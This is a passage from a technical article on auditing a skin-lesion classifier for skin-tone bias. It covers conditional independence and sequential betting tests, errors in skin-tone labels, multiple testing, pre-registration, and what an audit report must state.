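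The experiment has two limitations as a model for an audit. Lohaus and colleagues changed a number inside an approximation of the network rather than changing the photograph. The networks also reached only approximate parity. A gap of around 10 percentage points remained for attractiveness, so a test with enough data would still have rejected plain independence. Still, the results show that reducing a disparity can make a network more dependent on the attribute.

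The same could happen with conditional independence, as with the lesion model mentioned at the start, which corrects for low contrast on dark skin. If its correction adds 0.1 to the score, an edit that changed the detected tone but kept the contrast would change the score by 0.1, revealing the correction.

Whether this use is acceptable is partly a legal question. Lohaus and colleagues argue that such networks treat people differently because of their race or sex, and that this is likely to be unlawful in many situations under US law, even when it is meant to reduce a disparity. They cite a 1991 amendment to Title VII that prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. Their analysis concerns areas such as employment, education and housing, so it does not settle whether a health service may correct for the lower contrast of lesions on dark skin.

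## Running the test on a deployed classifier

The auditor makes most of the choices in an audit of the urgency model before computing any kernels. These choices determine which patients the result describes and how far anyone can trust it.

### Drawing the sample

The natural population is everyone who used the service in a stated period, and the simplest sample is a random draw from its logs. A public research dataset is a poor substitute. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) examined the 10,015 images of ISIC18, also known as HAM10000. Two methods of estimating skin tone agreed in placing only eight images in the darker half of a six-type scale. A dermatologist thought those eight were probably dark photographs of lighter skin. An audit on this dataset would mostly compare light tones with one another.

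The auditor can deliberately sample more darker-skinned patients. If selection depends only on skin tone and the covariates, a model that satisfies conditional independence in the population also satisfies it in the sample. If selection also depends on the score, as it did for the biopsied patients, the model may not satisfy it in the sample even if it does in the population.

The test also assumes independent cases, but some patients send several photographs. If 500 patients each sent two nearly identical ones and the auditor treated them as 1,000 cases, a correlation test at the 5% level would raise false alarms about 17% of the time. The auditor should use one photograph per patient.

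### Scores or decisions

An audit usually needs fewer cases with scores than with yes-or-no decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues measured the difference in sequential audits. On census data from California, one income classifier's positive rates for men and women differed by 0.09, above the tolerance of 0.05. Auditing it took an average of 2,349 queries with decisions, 2,157 with scores and 708 with log-odds.

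The advantage disappeared for true positive rates. The same classifier's gap in true positive rate was 0.02, which is acceptable, and most audits of its decisions accepted it. Audits of its log-odds usually ended without a verdict. An audit of log-odds tests a different quantity and needs its own tolerance, because the same gap in probability can correspond to very different gaps in log-odds. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand which output the verdict will be about.

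### Recording skin tone

The best instrument for measuring skin tone is a colorimeter, which measures colour at the skin's surface. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one on 47 of its 64 patients. Repeated readings had an intraclass correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same colour measure, calculated from close-up photographs, had an intraclass correlation between 0.00 and 0.19 with the colorimeter readings.

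People do better than this, but not well. Online workers who assigned Fitzpatrick types from the close-up photographs matched the dermatologists' in-person assessment 55.8% of the time. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators using a ten-tone scale agreed exactly for 38.8% of people and to within one tone for 88%.

Annotators may also avoid the ends of the scale. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated the faces of 90 hospital patients, who also rated themselves. Patients often chose values near the ends of the scale, while annotators preferred the middle. The patients had no mirror, so the errors may be theirs rather than the annotators'. But if annotators do rate extreme tones too close to the middle, an audit will have trouble detecting a disparity that affects only the darkest skin.

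### What random errors cost

Suppose 10% of patients have darker skin, and the recorded label is wrong for a random 15% of each group. Among 1,000 patients, 220 have a "darker" label, but only 85 of them actually have darker skin. The correlation between the recorded and true labels is

(0.085 − 0.10 × 0.22) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.22 × 0.78) = 0.063 / 0.124 = 0.51.

If Z does not predict skin tone, the correlation between score and recorded tone is also about half what it would be with perfect labels, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1/0.51², or 3.9. Detecting the earlier gap of 0.02 takes about 34,000 photographs instead of 8,700.

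The errors also shrink the estimated gap to 37% of its true size. A model with a true gap of 0.05 would have an estimated gap of 0.018 between the labelled groups, so with enough photographs it would pass a tolerance test with a limit of 0.02.

Random errors do not cause false alarms, and neither do errors that depend only on the true skin tone and Z.

### Why errors related to the image are worse

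Dim light can affect both the skin-tone label and the score. Suppose that a fifth of the photographs in each group are dim, and that the model scores them 0.1 lower, whatever the skin tone. A labeller gets every well-lit photograph right but mistakes half of the lighter-skinned patients in dim photographs for darker-skinned ones. Only 9% of the labels are wrong, but 58% of the patients labelled as darker-skinned have dim photographs, compared with 11% of the others, so the audit finds a gap of 0.047 where none exists. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a correlation test on 930 photographs would detect this false gap 80% of the time, and more often with a larger sample.

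*CAMEO* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing skin conditions and sorts its test images by an automatic estimate of skin tone. Images in the "dark" group were often dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself, and the paper leaves the comparison out of its results. Lighting can also distort human labels. Weir and colleagues' raters judged skin 0.7 shades lighter from photographs taken in white light than in person, but slightly darker from photographs taken in cross-polarised light.

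How skin tone is estimated can change an audit's conclusion. Kalb and colleagues grouped one classifier's predictions by three automatic estimates of skin tone. Accuracy fell as skin got darker with one estimate, was lowest for the lightest and darkest skin with another, and was lowest for the lightest skin with the third. Two of the methods differed only in which version of the inverse tangent function they used, but they disagreed on about a fifth of the images.

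Race inferred from other records can have similar faults. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, inferred the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. They matched the voters to typical car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. With self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mislabelling unrelated to price would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with inferred race the gap was $3.42, probably because both the inference and the premium depend on the postcode. White residents of mostly Black areas are more likely to be mislabelled as Black and also pay the higher local prices.

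An auditor who has to use skin-tone labels from photographs should also use a colorimeter to measure skin tone in a random subsample of patients. The auditor should use these measurements to estimate the labels' error rate and to check whether the errors are associated with the model's score among patients with the same true skin tone and covariates.

Recorded covariates need the same check. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) found that, among patients with the same disease, the odds that an expert's description of a skin photograph mentioned redness were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. If Z includes recorded redness, "no redness" may mean different things for patients with dark skin and patients with light skin.

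### Splitting the data and fixing the plan

The auditor next splits the photographs into a training set, used to fit the regressions and choose the kernel, and a test set. All of a patient's photographs should go in the same set. Someone other than the auditor should hold the test patients' skin tone labels until the analysis plan is final. Meanwhile, the auditor can try out every step on the training set and measure power by adding artificial disparities to it.

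The plan should include the random seed that determines the split, because a different split would give a different p-value. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran audits that recommend a method for reducing bias. Rerunning an audit with a different seed changed the recommendation in 54% of comparisons, while hiding some or all of the group labels during training changed it in 37%. The new seed also changed which records the audit used, so the 54% includes sampling variation. The auditor should report the p-value from the planned split as the result, and report p-values from other splits only to show how stable that result is.

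### Why repeated testing breaks ordinary p-values

A deployed model scores new patients every day, so a health service may want to test it regularly. An ordinary p-value is valid for a single test at a sample size chosen without looking at the results. If the model satisfies conditional independence and the service tests it monthly on new patients at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

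Adding each month's patients to the earlier ones and retesting them all does not solve the problem. With a correlation test, the chance of a false alarm is 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. An auditor who stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will therefore eventually reject every model.

### The sequential kernel test

He and Sutherland's test avoids this problem by betting. It rejects when a stake that starts at 1 reaches 20. If no bet is favourable on average, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 5%. A higher probability would by itself push the expected stake above 20 × 0.05 = 1. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds whenever the auditor chooses to stop.

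Each batch serves first as test data. It then helps to estimate how much the next payoff would vary by chance, and after that it joins the data for the regressions and the choice of conditioning kernel. The auditor therefore settles every bet before seeing the cases it concerns. Using the products mᵢⱼ from the KCI statistic, the basic payoff is

V = (average mᵢⱼ between earlier and new cases) / (average mᵢⱼ among earlier cases + ε),

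where ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. Under conditional independence and with exact embeddings, the payoff averages zero. If there is dependence, both averages approach KCI as data accumulate, so the payoff approaches 1 even when the dependence is weak. An auditor who bet half the stake each time and always received a payoff of 1 would reach 20 after eight batches. The early payoffs are much noisier than this, so a real audit takes longer.

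The payoff can fall below −1, which could make the stake negative, so the test limits each loss to the amount bet. Because this limit favours the auditor, the test also subtracts a small amount from every payoff. This subtraction would make the bets exactly fair if the auditor knew the distribution of payoffs under conditional independence, but the test approximates that distribution with a normal one.

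He and Sutherland's guarantee therefore covers only a fixed number of batches, T:

P(false alarm within T batches) ≤ α · exp(λ₁U₁ + … + λ_T U_T).

Here λₜ is the fraction of the stake bet on batch t, and Uₜ is an upper limit on the average unfair payoff. Besides the term for regression errors, Uₜ includes terms from the normal approximation, which shrink as batches get larger but not as their number grows. With the unfair gain of 1% per batch used earlier, the bound reaches 100% after 300 batches, or 6,000 photographs in batches of 20. The formula also contains constants with no stated value, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate a false alarm rate for a particular audit.

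The theory also assumes that cases are independent and come from an unchanging population. The second assumption fails whenever a live service updates its model, and perhaps also when its patients change with the seasons.

He and Sutherland's kernel test has given encouraging results in experiments. One experiment used simple drawings of shapes to test whether the full picture gives any information about the shape that a cropped copy does not. When the crop contained the whole object, conditional independence held, but the rejection rates of three rival sequential tests quickly approached 100%. The kernel test raised far fewer false alarms. All four tests detected the dependence when the crop cut off part of the object. In a simulation with three covariates, where the dependence varied with a covariate that affected neither variable's average, only the kernel test combined reasonable false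 alarm rates with reliable detection. None of the experiments involved auditing a trained image classifier, so an auditor should first try the test on scores constructed to satisfy conditional independence.

### Other sequential audits

Pitsiorlas and colleagues' method addresses a simpler question because it compares positive rates or true positive rates without adjusting for covariates. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) also leaves out covariates and compares the groups' average outputs. This simple comparison allows an exact guarantee, and the paper includes versions for sampling rules and average outputs that change over time.

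| Sequential audit | Null hypothesis | Can it accept the model? | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Sutherland | Score and attribute are independent given Z | No | Approximate, for a fixed number of batches |
| Pitsiorlas and colleagues | The gap in rates is within a tolerance | Yes | No exact limit |
| *Auditing Fairness by Betting* | Average outputs are equal, or differ by at most a tolerance | No | Exact, whenever the auditor stops |

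Stopping early saves queries but can make the audit less accurate. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues audited positive rates on the California data, they reached the right verdict in 70% to 75% of runs, after about 2,400 queries on average. With a fixed sample of 4,000, they reached it in 95% to 100%. Most of the shortfall came from runs that ended without a verdict, but in another comparison, 2 of 20 runs rejected an acceptable model.

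Of the three methods, only the kernel test accounts for lesion size, but its false alarm limit is the hardest to verify. If a health service mainly wants to know whether flagging rates have diverged since the last full audit, the exact betting test on averages is a better monitor.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Suppose an auditor runs 60 tests, one for each combination of three sets of covariates, four kernel lengthscales and five subgroups of patients. If the tests were independent, a model that satisfied every null hypothesis would still have a 95% chance of at least one rejection at the 5% level. Selective reporting can also produce a pass. If a model is biased and each of ten independent tests has 80% power, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them fails to reject. Tests on the same photographs usually agree more than independent ones, so the real figures would be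 lower, but an auditor would still have plenty of freedom to choose the verdict by choosing which tests to report.

The way an auditor groups skin tones can determine whether a classifier passes. For one network in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, the equalized-odds gap was 13.1 percentage points with three groups and 24.0 with six. With a tolerance of 15 points, the network would pass with three groups and fail with six.

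*Fairness Hacking* (2023) recommends defining the sensitive categories before applying any fairness metric. An auditor can do this by depositing a dated plan with a regulator or a public registry. The plan should specify the main test, its covariates and kernels, the subgroups and the stopping rule. Registration prevents the auditor from choosing an analysis based on its result, but it doesn't justify a poor choice of Z.

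If the plan includes several tests, the auditor can limit false alarms with a multiple-testing correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 60 tests would need a p-value below 0.00083. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5% if every p-value is valid. The correction also reduces power. A test with 80% power at the 5% level would have only 29% at the corrected level. Holm's method has the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni.

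Correcting for false alarms makes rejection harder, so it does not make a pass more trustworthy, and a developer could benefit from adding irrelevant tests. With tolerance tests, each subgroup can be tested at the 5% level without correction if the model passes only when every subgroup's gap is within tolerance. A model that should fail has at least one subgroup whose gap is too large, and the chance of wrongly passing that subgroup is at most 5%. A correction is necessary if the auditor instead plans to certify whichever subgroups pass.

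When a choice has several reasonable options, *One Model Many Scores* (2023) recommends a multiverse analysis, which runs every plausible combination of choices and reports all the results. This shows which choices change the verdict, but it doesn't provide a single error rate, and someone still has to decide which combinations are plausible. It therefore works best as a supplement to a registered main test.

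### When a result lapses

An audit result applies to one model, one use and one population. Retraining the model can change any group's scores. If the service acts only on flags, a new cut-off can also change the result. A camera or app update can create a disparity even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model scores blurred photographs 0.4 lower, and 10% of photographs are blurred in both groups. If an update raises that share to 30% for darker-skinned patients only, their average score will fall by 0.08.

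A change in the distribution of the covariates alone does not break conditional independence. If scores and skin tone are independent at every lesion diameter, they remain so when large lesions become more common. But an audit with few large lesions may have missed a disparity among them, and that disparity would then affect more people. Changes in something the audit did not record, such as which clinics refer patients, can break conditional independence.

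The health service should therefore repeat the audit after any change to the model, image processing or app, and when the mix of patients moves outside the range of the original sample. If an auditor restarts a betting test with a stake of 1 after every update, each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

### What an audit report must state

According to Tomar, New York City's Local Law 144 already requires published audits of hiring software to include some of this information, namely where the data came from and how many people's demographic category is unknown. Ferrara and colleagues would report a negative result as "no evidence of residual use", but "no evidence of residual association" is more accurate because the test cannot establish use. They also recommend running a test without covariates alongside the conditional one to show whether the groups' outputs differ before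 adjustment.

For others to interpret its result, a report on the lesion model must state:

- the model version, the camera and app versions, and the dates of the photographs
- the population, the sampling method, and the number of patients at each skin tone, including those whose tone is unknown
- the output tested, and whether it was a score or a decision
- how the auditor recorded skin tone, with the error rate and any association between errors and scores
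- the covariates in Z, how the auditor measured them, and why each one justifies a different score
- the kernels, regressions, data split and method of calculating the p-value
- the false alarm rate on data constructed to satisfy conditional independence, and the power against disparities of a stated size
- every test the auditor planned and every test the auditor ran, with the registration date, stopping rule and corrections
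- the p-value, and the estimated gap in scores or flagging rates with a confidence interval, both with and without adjustment for Z
- the changes that would require a new audit.
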